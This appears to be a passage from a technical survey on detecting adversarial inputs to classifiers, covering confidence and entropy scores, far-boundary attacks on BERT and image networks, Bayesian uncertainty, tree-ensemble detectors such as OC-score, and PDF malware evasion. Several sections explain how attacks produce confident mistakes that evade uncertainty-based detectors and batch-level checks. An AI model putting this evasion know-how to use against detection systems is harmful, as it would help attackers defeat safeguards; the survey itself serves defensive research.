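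| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every text | 100% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Flag half of the texts at random | 50% | 50% | 50.0 |
| RDE on far-boundary TextFooler examples, SST-2 | 31.9% | 10% | 45.0 |
| Flag 10% of the texts at random | 10% | 10% | 16.7 |

RDE caught about three times as many attacks as guessing would at the same false alarm rate, and its AUC was 0.815. Its F1 was below 50 because the threshold was strict. Flagging every text would give a higher F1, although it would not distinguish adversarial texts from others.

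The drop in detection from ordinary to far-boundary attacks is still real, because both tests used the same false alarm rate. In a few cases, detection fell to about the level of guessing. On SNLI, the maximum softmax probability caught only 10.2% of far-boundary misspelling attacks at a false alarm rate of 10%. Its AUC was 0.645, so it still tended to rank attacked texts as less certain than natural ones, but few attacked texts were as uncertain as the least certain 10% of natural texts.

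The lowest result was an F1 of 15.6, when RDE protected a BiLSTM, an older type of language network, against ordinary TextFooler examples. That corresponds to a detection rate of about 9%, slightly worse than flagging 10% of inputs at random. A detector based on internal features can therefore miss adversarial examples that lie near the boundary.

### Image attacks that continue past the boundary

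Common image attacks do not stop at a set probability. Projected gradient descent changes an image in small steps that increase the network's loss, and keeps every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. The loss is usually −log p(true class). With two classes, it is 0.69 at the decision boundary, 2.3 when the true class has a probability of 0.1, and 4.6 when it has a probability of 0.01. Steps that increase the loss therefore continue to make the network more confident in the wrong class after the prediction has flipped.

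Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how this affects detection. They used 14 publicly available networks from five design families, all trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They tested each network three times, with a different random selection of images each time, and attacked 500 images in each of the 42 runs.

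The maximum softmax probability separated clean from attacked images with these AUCs:

| Largest change to a colour value | AUC |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 |

The smallest limit let each colour value change by two of its 256 levels in either direction, which was enough to push the AUC below 0.5. At 8/255, the network was more confident on the attacked image in about 98% of random pairs of one attacked and one clean image. The energy score, which combines a network's raw outputs into a single number, gave almost the same AUCs, so the problem is not specific to the softmax formula.

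The AUC of 0.370 at the smallest limit may reflect a mixture of outcomes. If 36% of the attacked images ended near the boundary and ranked as less certain than every clean image, while the others ranked as they do at 8/255, the AUC would be about 0.37. Failed attacks could also have contributed, because lowering the true class's probability without flipping the prediction makes the network less certain.

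Kalita and Singh found that the same networks' confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions on clean images with an AUC of 0.920. On a mixture of clean images and images attacked at 2/255, the AUC fell to 0.32, so withholding the least confident predictions would tend to remove correct ones and keep the mistakes. A confidence threshold that works well on ordinary errors therefore can't be assumed to catch attacks.

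Kalita and Singh report that a rival detector, which checks whether predictions stay the same after mild changes to the image, beat the maximum softmax probability in all 42 runs at every limit. They had predicted this before running the experiment. They don't report how much the detection AUCs varied between runs. The three runs for each network also used the same trained weights, so they show less about variation than 42 separately trained networks would. The attack results cover only one data set of 32 × 32 pixel images.

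Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tracked a single image as they let an attack change it more. They measured the entropy of the network's prediction, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Entropy rose as the image approached the decision boundary and was close to its maximum where the prediction flipped. With larger changes, entropy fell as the network became confident in the wrong class.

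Their detection results on handwritten digits follow the same pattern. For an iterative attack that used all its steps, entropy had an AUC of 0.94 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.12 of its range, but only 0.64 at a limit of 0.30. For DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary, the larger limit only lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.87.

On CIFAR-10, however, the AUC for the iterative attack rose from 0.84 to 0.95 when the limit doubled from 0.02 to 0.04. This may be consistent with Kalita and Singh's results despite the apparent contradiction. Tuna and colleagues turned entropy into a detector by training a logistic regression on clean, noisy and attacked images, and such a model can learn to treat unusually low entropy as the sign of an attack. Reversing the ranking in Kalita and Singh's tests would similarly give AUCs of 0.895 at 4/255 and 0.977 at 8/255. This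 explanation is uncertain because the AUCs alone do not show which direction the regression learned. A reversed detector would also be poor at catching attacks that stop at the boundary, as it was for tree ensembles.

### Bayesian models

An ordinary network has one set of weights and gives one probability for each class. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from many sets of weights that fit the training data, and it estimates uncertainty from how much those predictions differ. In principle, this uncertainty could be high for an adversarial example even when the average prediction is fairly confident.

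In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal tested this on photographs of cats and dogs. They approximated a Bayesian network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and made 20 predictions for each image. They compared the entropy of the average prediction with the mutual information, which is

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

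Mutual information is zero if all 20 predictions are identical, even if each gives both classes a probability of 0.5. It is high when the predictions are confident but contradict each other.

With dropout, entropy had an AUC of 0.05 to 0.07 for two iterative attacks, while mutual information had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.73. Without dropout, entropy had an AUC of 0.30 to 0.35 for the same network. Because there were only two classes, the ambiguity score has the same AUCs as entropy. At face value, the averaged probability was almost perfectly misleading, while mutual information was of some use.

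But in *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) traced the positive result to coding errors. They found that the uncertainty of Bayesian networks did not reliably flag attacked images, either in the corrected experiment or in their own tests. The entropy figures came from the same code, so they may be wrong too. Kalita and Singh's results are better evidence that an attack can push confidence-based detection far below chance.

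Mutual information is also limited as a detection signal. Average entropy cannot be negative, so mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. If the averaged probability is 0.99, that entropy is 0.056, compared with a maximum of 0.693 for two classes, so mutual information is at most 0.056. Smith and Gal point out that an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident enough also forces mutual information down. A detector could still work if mutual information were even lower for normal images, but the difference would be small.

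Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for mistakes that appear normal in both confidence and uncertainty. They attacked a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model whose outputs vary smoothly with the input. Their attack minimised the l2 size of the change while requiring a confidence above 0.95 in the wrong class and an uncertainty no higher than the original input's. They tested it on small two-class tasks: spam detection, two pairs of handwritten digits and two pairs of clothing types.

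The attack always changed the classifier's prediction, although the confidence often ended just below the target, at about 0.948. On these tasks, an attacker could usually get low uncertainty as well as high confidence without changing the input much more. For the digits 3 and 8, the average size of the change was 0.029 when the attack required only high confidence and 0.030 when it also required low uncertainty. For 1 and 9, it was 0.053 either way.

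Grosse and colleagues then gave the altered inputs to separate Bayesian neural networks. On unaltered inputs, these networks were generally confident when right and uncertain when wrong. But they misclassified many of the altered inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty, and classified some correctly with low confidence. The paper shows this with histograms and reports no AUCs, so it does not establish how many attacks a particular threshold would miss.

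For comparison, they used adversarial examples from another attack, aimed at an ordinary network and set to favour confident mistakes. These fooled the Bayesian networks less often, and when they did, uncertainty was usually high. The examples made to produce low uncertainty in the Gaussian process, however, often produced low uncertainty in the Bayesian networks too. Confidence in a wrong answer therefore does not always carry over from one model to another.

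## Ordinary inputs near 0.5 and the false alarms they cause

A detector that flags inputs with predicted probabilities near 0.5 can miss attacks that produce confident mistakes, and it can also flag inputs that nobody has altered. A bank that holds back every application with a probability near 0.5 will also hold back those of honest borderline applicants, who may far outnumber the attackers.

### Why normal inputs get probabilities near 0.5

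Some ordinary inputs have a p near 0.5 because the classes overlap. Suppose that 55% of applicants with a certain income and seniority repay their loans and 45% don't, for reasons missing from the bank's data. The best possible model gives all of them a p of 0.55, and more training examples wouldn't change that number.

*Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics* (Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, 2019) works through a simple case of overlap. Each input is a single number s, spread evenly between −10 and 10, and its true class is the sign of s after random noise is added. With the noise they chose, the probability of the positive class is σ(s). The best possible classifier predicts "positive" whenever s is above zero and is right 93% of the time. Their formulas imply that about 90% of its mistakes have an s between −2.6 and 2.6, although only 26% of inputs fall in that range.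 Even without an attacker, then, most errors fall near the boundary, and the other 10% are confident mistakes.

Noisy labels make normal inputs more ambiguous. If a random share q of the training labels is wrong, a model that fits the labels well learns q + (1 − 2q)p instead of the true probability p. With 10% of labels wrong, an input that is certainly positive gets a probability of 0.9, and its ambiguity rises from 0 to 0.2. Such an input would reach 0.5 only if random errors affected half of the labels in its region.

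Sparse data can have a similar effect. XGBoost shrinks a leaf's value towards zero when few training examples reach it. Suppose the first tree starts from p = 0.5 and one of its leaves holds only positive examples. With the default penalty, and before scaling by the learning rate, the leaf's value is 1.0 (p = 0.73) if it holds four examples and 1.98 (p = 0.88) if it holds 400.

Averaging also moves a random forest's p away from 0 and 1. If an input is certainly positive but each tree has a 10% chance of voting the wrong way, the forest's p will be about 0.9, because no tree can output more than 1 to make up for those that output 0. *When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) reports votes from a forest of 1,000 trees that detects malicious PDF files. The trees were unanimous on only 54% of 99,727 harmless documents from a real network, but the vote was between 25% and 75% for only 0.46%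 of them. Averaging therefore often moved p away from the extremes but rarely brought it near the middle.

The number of ambiguous normal inputs also depends on how hard the task is. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy, its mean ambiguity is 2 × (1 − accuracy). In the 2022 experiments by Devos and colleagues, XGBoost classified 87% of the clothing images and 99% of the webspam inputs correctly, which would give mean ambiguities of 0.26 and 0.02. An overconfident model will have a lower mean than this, as happened on phoneme, but its ambiguity score is less useful for identifying wrong predictions.

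High classifier accuracy doesn't guarantee that the detector will work, because detection also depends on the attacks. XGBoost was as accurate on ijcnn1 as on webspam, but ambiguity was much worse at detecting attacks on ijcnn1.

### Two ways to reach 0.5

Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities from ten member classifiers. The average is 0.5 if all ten members output 0.5, but also if five output 0 and five output 1. The ambiguity score is 1 in both cases, although in the first the members agree that the input could belong to either class, and in the second they are all certain but contradict each other.

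Entropy can separate the two cases. As Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, set out, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

The disagreement term is the mutual information from the tests of Bayesian networks, so this is the same formula rearranged.

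| Outputs of the ten members | Average p | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Five at 0.2, five at 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Five at 0, five at 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Researchers usually call the average member entropy aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data would not remove. They call the disagreement among members epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about the right model. Under this interpretation, overlapping classes should produce the pattern in the first row, and sparse data should produce the pattern in the last.

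That reading can fail for a random forest. The trees in the PDF detector grow until every leaf contains a single class, so each tree outputs 0 or 1, which has zero entropy. All of the forest's uncertainty then counts as disagreement, even if it comes from overlapping classes and no amount of data would remove it. The split between disagreement and per-tree entropy therefore depends on tree depth as well as on why the input is hard.

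The split doesn't carry over directly to boosted trees, because each tree adds a correction to the sum of the trees before it rather than classifying the input on its own. If a hundred trees each add 0.05 to the score, their total of 5 gives a probability of about 0.99. But passing each contribution through the sigmoid function separately would give a hundred identical, highly uncertain predictions of about 0.51. One could instead train several complete boosted ensembles on different random samples, treat each as a member, and split the entropy of their average. This multiplies the computation needed for training and prediction, which removes much of the appeal of using a score that the model already provides.

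### Disagreement between networks on attacked images

If adversarial examples exploit the peculiarities of one model, other models should disagree about them, and disagreement might detect them better than total entropy does. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with ensembles of ten neural networks on four image data sets. They attacked a single network from the ensemble, changing each colour value by up to 8/255, and kept only the images that this network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it.

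The result depended on the attack. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that increases the network's loss, made the attacked network less certain. Disagreement detected the resulting images less well than total entropy or average member entropy did.

The other attack, projected gradient descent, made the attacked network more certain than it had been about the original images. That network's entropy was worse than guessing at detecting the attacked images, but the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction rose slightly, and disagreement measures were the best detectors. This is probably because the attack's many steps made the attacked network highly confident in the wrong class but had less effect on the other nine.

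This gives some support for examining an ensemble's members separately, but the attacker in these tests targeted only one of the ten networks. Schweighofer and colleagues did not attack the ensemble's average, though they expect similar results because adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks. An attacker who can lower the loss of all ten networks at once could directly reduce both disagreement and total entropy.

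### Divided votes on malicious PDFs

Smutz and Stavrou used disagreement in a working malware detector. PDFrate, the forest described above, judges a document by 202 features of its structure and metadata, such as the number of JavaScript objects it contains. Its score v is the share of trees that vote "malicious". They define the forest's mutual agreement as

A = 2 × |v − 0.5|,

which is one minus the ambiguity score, with the vote share in place of p.

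A conventional detector calls a document malicious if v is above 50%. Smutz and Stavrou call it benign at 25% or below and malicious at 75% or above, and label everything in between "uncertain". That range corresponds to an ambiguity above 0.5.

They tested this on malicious PDFs from two earlier studies of evasion. The Mimicus attack adds decoy structure to a malicious file so that it resembles harmless ones. In every version of the attack, the attacker knows the features PDFrate uses, and in some versions also knows the training data, the type of classifier, or both. Reverse Mimicry starts from a harmless file and hides malicious content in it with as few visible changes as possible. Each row of the table covers 100 malicious documents, scored by a forest trained on the public Contagio collection.

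| Attack | Benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicus, features known | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Mimicus, features and classifier type known | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Mimicus, features and training data known | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Mimicus, all three known | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Reverse Mimicry, JavaScript inserted | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Reverse Mimicry, executable file embedded | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Reverse Mimicry, second PDF embedded | 93 | 7 | 0 |

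With the usual 50% cut-off, 95 of the 100 documents from the best-informed Mimicus attacker would have passed as benign. Adding the uncertain range reduced that number to 33.

An attacker using Mimicus seeks the lowest possible score rather than the shortest distance, so the argument about stopping just past the boundary doesn't explain these divided votes. Mimicus can influence only 68 of the 202 features, and changing one often changes others, according to the 2015 version of the study (Smutz and Stavrou, *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*). The altered file ends up between a malicious document and a harmless one, so the trees disagree. An attacker with better control of the features could presumably get a lower score.

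The method often misses the embedded PDFs because PDFrate does not decompress the part of the file that contains the second document. Its features therefore describe an ordinary harmless PDF, and the trees agree in voting "benign". Even a stronger forest, trained on more than 100,000 documents from a university, labeled 81 of these 100 files benign, though it labeled none of the other Reverse Mimicry files benign. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden document and scored it separately, 97.6% of the trees in the Contagio forest and all of those in the university forest voted "malicious".

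Trees also have to differ from each other usefully. Smutz and Stavrou examined this with support vector machines, classifiers that separate the classes with a single surface. Under an attack designed for such a model, a single machine gave the malicious files an average probability of only 8.9% of being malicious. They built an ensemble of 100 machines, each using a random subset of the features, and it marked 97 of 100 attacked files as uncertain in one scenario and 92 in another. An ensemble in which each machine used all the features and a random subset of the training data caught none of them.

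An ensemble's votes can also split on inputs that are merely new. Smutz and Stavrou trained a forest to detect malicious Android apps, leaving out one family of malware at a time. On average, it marked 75% of the missing family as uncertain and 8% as malicious, whereas the original detector, a single linear model, recognised 51%. They attribute the uncertainty to trees extrapolating in different ways when an input is far from the training data. But trees can also extrapolate in the same way, and two of the 20 families mostly passed as benign. The forest also marked about 4.5% of harmless apps as uncertain, roughly ten times the rate for the university forest on PDFs.

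### When attacks are rare

A detector can be accurate on both normal and adversarial inputs and still be wrong about most of the inputs it flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are adversarial, and the detector flags 95% of the adversarial inputs and 5% of the normal ones. It then flags 95 adversarial inputs and 4,995 normal ones.

1. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 adversarial inputs.
2. It wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 normal ones, or 4,995.
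3. Of the 5,090 flags, 95 are right, which is 1.9%.

In general, if a share π of inputs is adversarial, t is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π)).

The 2023 tests of tree ensembles by Devos and colleagues used equal numbers of normal and adversarial inputs. With that mix, the same detector would make 47,500 correct flags and 2,500 wrong ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. An equal mix is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would face.

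If one input in a thousand is adversarial and a detector catches 95% of them, its false alarm rate must be below 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct. For an ambiguity detector, this means that fewer than one normal input in a thousand can have a p as close to 0.5 as the adversarial inputs do. No threshold can achieve this on tasks with overlapping classes.

Smutz and Stavrou report how the results of PDFrate's university forest change with the width of the uncertain range, on 99,727 harmless documents and on 100 Mimicus files from an attacker who did not know the training data. Nobody combined the two sets, but doing so would give roughly one attack per thousand documents.

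| Votes counted as uncertain | Harmless documents marked uncertain | Attacks marked uncertain | Attacks called benign | Share of uncertain documents that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–55% | 59 | 23 | 69 | 28% |
| 35–65% | 255 | 84 | 12 | 25% |
| 25–75% | 455 | 92 | 7 | 17% |
| 10–90% | about 1,270 | 100 | 0 | 7% |

Even at its best, this detector would be wrong about more than two thirds of the documents it flags. Narrowing the flagged probability range from 35–65% to 45–55% hardly improves the share of correct flags but lets through more than five times as many attacks.

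Of the 100,000 documents in the real network data, 273 were malicious, with no sign that any was an evasion attempt. The university forest gave all 273 a clear malicious vote, so every document it marked as uncertain was harmless. The Contagio forest marked 1,611 harmless documents and 19 malicious ones as uncertain, so 1.2% of its uncertain documents were malicious. The labels came from antivirus programs run months after the documents were collected, so an evasive file that those programs also missed would count as harmless.

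### Declining to predict

A flag on a normal input is a false alarm only if the flag is meant to detect altered inputs. If it is meant to mark inputs the model is likely to get wrong, flagging an applicant with a p of 0.52 is reasonable, because even a well-calibrated model would be wrong about 48% of such applicants.

Machine learning calls this a reject option: the model may decline to predict and pass the input to a person or a slower test. The survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, traces work on it back to 1970. That is the year of C. K. Chow's paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections, which contains what is now called Chow's rule. Let a wrong prediction cost 1, a rejection cost c and a correct prediction nothing. Predicting has an expected cost of 1 − confidence, so the model should reject an input when

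1 − confidence > c.

With two classes, this is the same as rejecting when the ambiguity score exceeds 2c. If a wrong loan decision costs the bank 1,000 and a manual review costs 100, c is 0.1, and the bank should review every application with p between 0.1 and 0.9. If a review costs more than half as much as a mistake, rejecting is never worthwhile. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate and the two kinds of mistake cost the same.

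Smutz and Stavrou measured the benefit in 2015 on 12,000 PDFs, half of them malicious, from the file-scanning service VirusTotal. The university forest marked 3.7% of them as uncertain, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 98.1% to just over 99%. They write that 34% of the uncertain documents would otherwise have been misclassified, though the counts in their tables give 29%. By either figure, most of the rejected predictions were correct, but their error rate was at least 15 times the overall rate of 1.9%. The older Contagio forest rejected 19% of the documents, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 82% to 91%.

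Schweighofer and colleagues found a similar benefit for image ensembles on unaltered images. They measured accuracy while letting the ensemble reject anywhere from none to half of the images, and averaged the results over that range and over four data sets. The average was 83.0% with random rejection, 90.2% when the images with the highest total entropy were rejected first, and 90.1% with rejection by disagreement. The choice between entropy and disagreement therefore made almost no difference for ordinary errors.

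If the model would have misclassified 29% of the 4,995 inputs behind the false alarms in the base-rate example, the same share as the university forest on VirusTotal, holding them back prevents about 1,450 ordinary mistakes, compared with the 95 attacks flagged. The operator still has to review all 5,090 inputs, and whether that is worthwhile depends on c.

Reviewing uncertain documents can also improve the model. Smutz and Stavrou took 10,000 further documents from the same network and found 200 that the Contagio forest had scored above 25%, which they added to its training data with the correct labels. The number of harmless documents marked uncertain in the 100,000 then fell from 1,611 to 209, compared with 182 when they added all 10,000. The change also moved 14 of the 273 malicious documents to just below a 50% vote, but they remained in the uncertain range.

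All of this is ambiguity rejection, which Hendrickx and colleagues and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) both distinguish from novelty rejection. In the 2025 paper's terms, ambiguity rejection applies where the correct label is unclear, and novelty rejection where there was little or no training data. A forest's divided votes sometimes catch novelty as well, as they did with the unfamiliar Android malware. An adversarial example that the model classifies confidently has low ambiguity, so Chow's rule accepts it. If it also lies very close to normal inputs, a novelty test based on its features will probably accept it too.

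### Reversing flagged predictions

Declining to predict is different from assuming the prediction is wrong. If a detector really could identify adversarial examples, a two-class system could reverse every flagged prediction. Echauz and colleagues show that reversing flagged predictions can make a good classifier worse.

They return to the one-dimensional case and train a detector to tell the best classifier's errors from its correct predictions, using an equal mix of the two. The detector flags an input when s is between −2.6 and 2.6. Reversing the flagged predictions lowers the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 79%. It also distorts the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, because inputs just above s = 0 now rank as less likely to be positive than those just below it.

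The equal mix causes this problem. In normal use, only 7% of the classifier's predictions are wrong, and even within the flagged range it is right about 76% of the time. The chance of an error is 7% at the edges of the range and reaches 50% only at s = 0, so reversing a prediction never makes it more likely to be correct. Withholding the flagged predictions works much better, since the classifier is right 99% of the time on the remaining 74% of inputs.

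Echauz and colleagues found the same effect with a neural network that separates handwritten 1s from other digits. Reversing predictions near the boundary raised the false positive rate on normal images almost tenfold.

Reversing flagged predictions does help during what they call an adversarial campaign, when attacks are so common that half of all inputs fool the classifier. In the one-dimensional case, with errors distributed as before, reversal then raises accuracy from 50% to about 84%. The operator therefore has to know whether a campaign is under way before acting on the flags.

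The total number of ambiguous inputs can help reveal an attack, even when most individual flags are wrong. Echauz and colleagues suggest watching for an unusual number of scores near the threshold, which requires no true labels. The university forest marked 455 of 99,727 harmless PDFs as uncertain. If documents arrived independently and the traffic stayed the same, that number would typically vary by about 21 between batches. The 92 uncertain documents from the Mimicus attack would raise it by more than four times that amount. Echauz and colleagues point out that attackers can avoid this check too, by sending only inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

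## Detectors that use more than the final probability

A rule that only looks for probabilities near 0.5 misses confident mistakes. Some detectors also use the model's intermediate computations, such as which leaves an input reaches. Others run the model again on slightly altered copies of the input and measure how its prediction changes, or compare whole batches of inputs with normal ones.

### Comparing leaves with those from training

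Very different combinations of leaves can add up to the same score in a tree ensemble. Devos and colleagues' detector, OC-score, compares the combinations directly.

1. Run the training inputs through the ensemble and keep the ones it classifies correctly. Record each one's output configuration, the list of leaves it reaches.
2. Separate these configurations by class, so that each class has its own reference set.
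3. For a new input, find the predicted class and the output configuration.
4. Compare this configuration with every one in the predicted class's reference set, counting the trees in which the leaves differ. The smallest count is the OC-score.

In symbols,

OC-score(x) = min h(OC(x), o′),

where OC(x) is the new input's configuration, o′ runs over the reference set, and h is the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two lists differ.

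Suppose the bank's model has five trees with four leaves each. In every tree, leaves 1 and 2 subtract 1 from the score, and leaves 3 and 4 add 1. The reference set for "approve" contains three past applicants.

| Applicant | Leaves reached in trees 1 to 5 | Score | p | OC-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | +5 | 0.99 | – |
| Reference B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | +5 | 0.99 | – |
| Reference C | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | +5 | 0.99 | – |
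| New, unaltered | 3, 3, 4, 4, 1 | +3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| New, altered | 4, 3, 3, 4, 1 | +3 | 0.95 | 3 |

Both new applicants have an ambiguity of 0.09, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The unaltered applicant differs from reference C in only one tree, but the altered one differs from each reference in three. Approved applicants reach the altered applicant's first four leaves, and rejected ones often reach the fifth, but no training applicant reached all five.

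Before the alteration, this applicant reached leaves 1, 3, 2, 4 and 1, and the bank correctly turned them down with a score of −1. The alteration changed the leaves in trees 1 and 3 only. The OC-score is 3 because the search covers only the predicted class. If it also included rejected applicants, one with the same leaves as the original would differ in only two trees, and the OC-score would fall to 2.

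Borderline applicants can also reach a mixture of leaves that favour different classes. But if the training data contain many similar mixtures, such an applicant gets a low OC-score even when p is near 0.5, so OC-score avoids some of the ambiguity score's false alarms. It also detected confident attacks well, with an average AUC of at least 0.93 for every kind of ensemble.

### How much the theorem assumes

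Devos and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, inputs with unlikely configurations have a higher expected OC-score than other inputs. A configuration is unlikely if a normal input reaches it with a probability below some small ε, and likely otherwise. The first assumption is that adversarial examples reach "unusual" configurations. An unlikely configuration is unusual if, for every number w, a normal input is no more likely to come within w leaves of it than within w leaves of a likely configuration. The second assumption is that no two splits in the ensemble are identical.

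Most of the conclusion is already in the definition of "unusual", as a short derivation shows.

1. Let q(w) be the chance that a random reference input comes within w leaves of a given configuration. With n independent reference inputs, the OC-score exceeds w only if none of them comes that close, which has a probability of (1 − q(w))ⁿ.
2. By definition, q(w) is no larger for an unusual configuration than for a likely one. The chance of exceeding w is therefore at least as high, whatever w is.
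3. The expected OC-score is the sum of these chances over w = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it is at least as high too. It is strictly higher because at w = 0, q is the probability of the configuration itself, which is smaller for an unlikely one.

The theorem also doesn't involve an attacker. Its unlikely inputs are normal data points that land in rarely visited boxes. Real ensembles have many such boxes, so some unaltered inputs will also get high scores. The theorem's assumption about splits is doubtful for images, where trees often share thresholds.

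Whether attacks produce unusual configurations is therefore an empirical question. The best evidence is the measured AUCs and the earlier finding that adversarial changes move inputs to new leaves in many more trees than random changes of the same size do.

### Search time and thresholds

Computing an OC-score requires comparing one list of leaves with every list in the reference set, so the time grows with both the number of trees and the size of the set. Devos and colleagues store each leaf number in a single byte and use processor instructions that compare 32 bytes at once. With all correctly classified training examples in the reference set, computing a score took less than 0.2 milliseconds on six of their eight data sets.

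The reference set can be much smaller. Keeping a random 10% of it barely lowered the AUC on the three data sets where the paper varied the set's size. On covtype, this left 41,700 examples and cut the time by 97%, more than the reduction in size alone would explain. The paper suggests that the smaller set may make better use of the processor's cache.

Choosing a threshold is harder. Devos and colleagues compare rankings and leave the threshold to the operator. As with ambiguity, the bank could set it from past applications, but only applications outside the reference set, because any application in the set has a distance of zero from itself. The score is also a whole number, so a small ensemble allows few thresholds.

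A threshold tuned for one model may be useless for another. When Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tuned OC-score for four intrusion detection tasks in 2024, the best thresholds were 1 for XGBoost models with 50 and 25 trees, and 13 and 10 for random forests with 50 and 25 trees. They picked the values that gave the best detection performance, which an operator couldn't do without examples of the attacks.

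### Faster versions for car networks

In their 2025 work on car networks, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used ensembles of 254 trees, while the original tests used at most 100. OC-score was so slow on the larger ensembles that even a 97% reduction in running time, as on covtype, would not have let it keep up with a fast network.

They first tried three standard tools for approximate nearest-neighbour search, which save time by not checking every candidate, but the false positive rates were unacceptable. This makes sense because an approximate search can miss the nearest configuration and return one farther away. Its errors therefore only raise OC-scores, and a normal input with a true score of 0 or 1 can easily end up above the threshold.

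Their solution, Maverick, replaces the search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. They train it on the reference configurations, so it should reproduce familiar combinations of leaves more accurately than unfamiliar ones. For each tree, they take the difference between the actual and reconstructed leaf numbers, capped at 1. They sum these differences and divide by √n, where n is the number of trees.

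Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe this as mathematically equivalent to OC-score, but their proof covers only the case where an input is compared with the nearest reference configuration. In that case, the capped error is the Hamming distance divided by √n. In use, Maverick compares the input with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which need not match any reference configuration. The proof also assumes that every adversarial example has a higher OC-score than every normal input, whereas the original theorem is about averages.

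The experiments support the replacement better than the proof does. On the two data sets, Maverick took an average of 0.074 and 0.056 milliseconds per message, making it 85 and 563 times as fast as OC-score. Both methods had false positive and false negative rates of 0.0% on one data set. On the other, Maverick's rates averaged 0.1% and 0.0%, and were 0.3% and 0.2% in its worst round. Training the autoencoder took between 21 and 199 minutes.

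These were easy tasks, though. Both ensembles classified ordinary test messages with an accuracy of 1.000, so few normal messages can have been near the decision boundary. A fast in-car network can carry 8,929 messages a second, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% could mean about nine false alarms every second.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2024 system, Iceman, uses the verification tool VoTE instead of output configurations. VoTE searches around each correctly classified training and validation input for every region where a change within the attacker's limit flips the prediction. Iceman then flags new inputs that lie in or near these regions, giving more weight to the features that matter most to the model. It was 5 to 115 times as fast as OC-score, after a one-off search of 33 to 155 minutes.

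Iceman's false positive rates were between 0% and 4% and its false negative rates were at most 1%, but these rates, like the AUCs in the same comparison, seem to describe the final classification of the traffic. The test also favoured Iceman, because VoTE generated both the regions and some of the attacks. Iceman stores the regions as separate intervals for each feature, so an input can match intervals from several regions without lying in any of them.

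### Removing words and switching off neurons

A detector can test how stable a neural network's predictions are, though the network has no leaves to compare. The detector in *ADDMU* runs two such tests on a text.

For model uncertainty, it runs the text through the network ten times, randomly switching off a fifth of the network's internal units each time. It then measures how much each class probability varies between runs and averages this variance over the classes. For data uncertainty, it leaves the network alone and randomly masks words in the text. If y is the original prediction and x₁ to x_N are the masked copies, the data uncertainty is

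DU = average of 1 − p(y | xᵢ) over the N copies.

A prediction gets a low value if it stays the same when a few words are masked. For most tasks, the detector uses 100 masked copies, with 25 at each of four masking rates from 10% to 40%.

The two measures have different scales, so the detector converts each one to a p-value, the share of clean training texts with at least as much uncertainty. It then combines the p-values by Fisher's method, which is equivalent to ranking texts by the product of the two. For example, a text with p-values of 0.1 and 0.1 has a product of 0.01, as does a text with 0.05 and 0.2. If the measures were independent, 5.6% of clean texts would have a product that low. The measures probably aren't independent, but this matters little because the threshold is set from the allowed false alarm rate.

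The table gives detection rates for attacks on BERT at a false alarm rate of at most 10%, averaged over the four attacks.

| Data set | ADDMU, ordinary attacks | ADDMU, far-boundary attacks | Maximum softmax probability, far-boundary attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.6% | 55.0% | 27.5% |
| AGNews | 97.8% | 89.0% | 72.9% |
| Yelp | 75.2% | 73.2% | 64.2% |
| SNLI | 60.5% | 46.1% | 22.5% |

On SST-2, ADDMU was hardly better than the maximum softmax probability at detecting ordinary attacks (60.6% against 58.7%), but it caught twice as many far-boundary attacks. So the extra runs helped most when the network gave the wrong class a high probability.

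Combining the two measures gave the best result in 70 of 96 comparisons, while each measure alone was best in 12. Masking words was less useful on SNLI. One likely reason is that a single word can determine whether one sentence follows from another, so masking words in a normal pair may also change the prediction.

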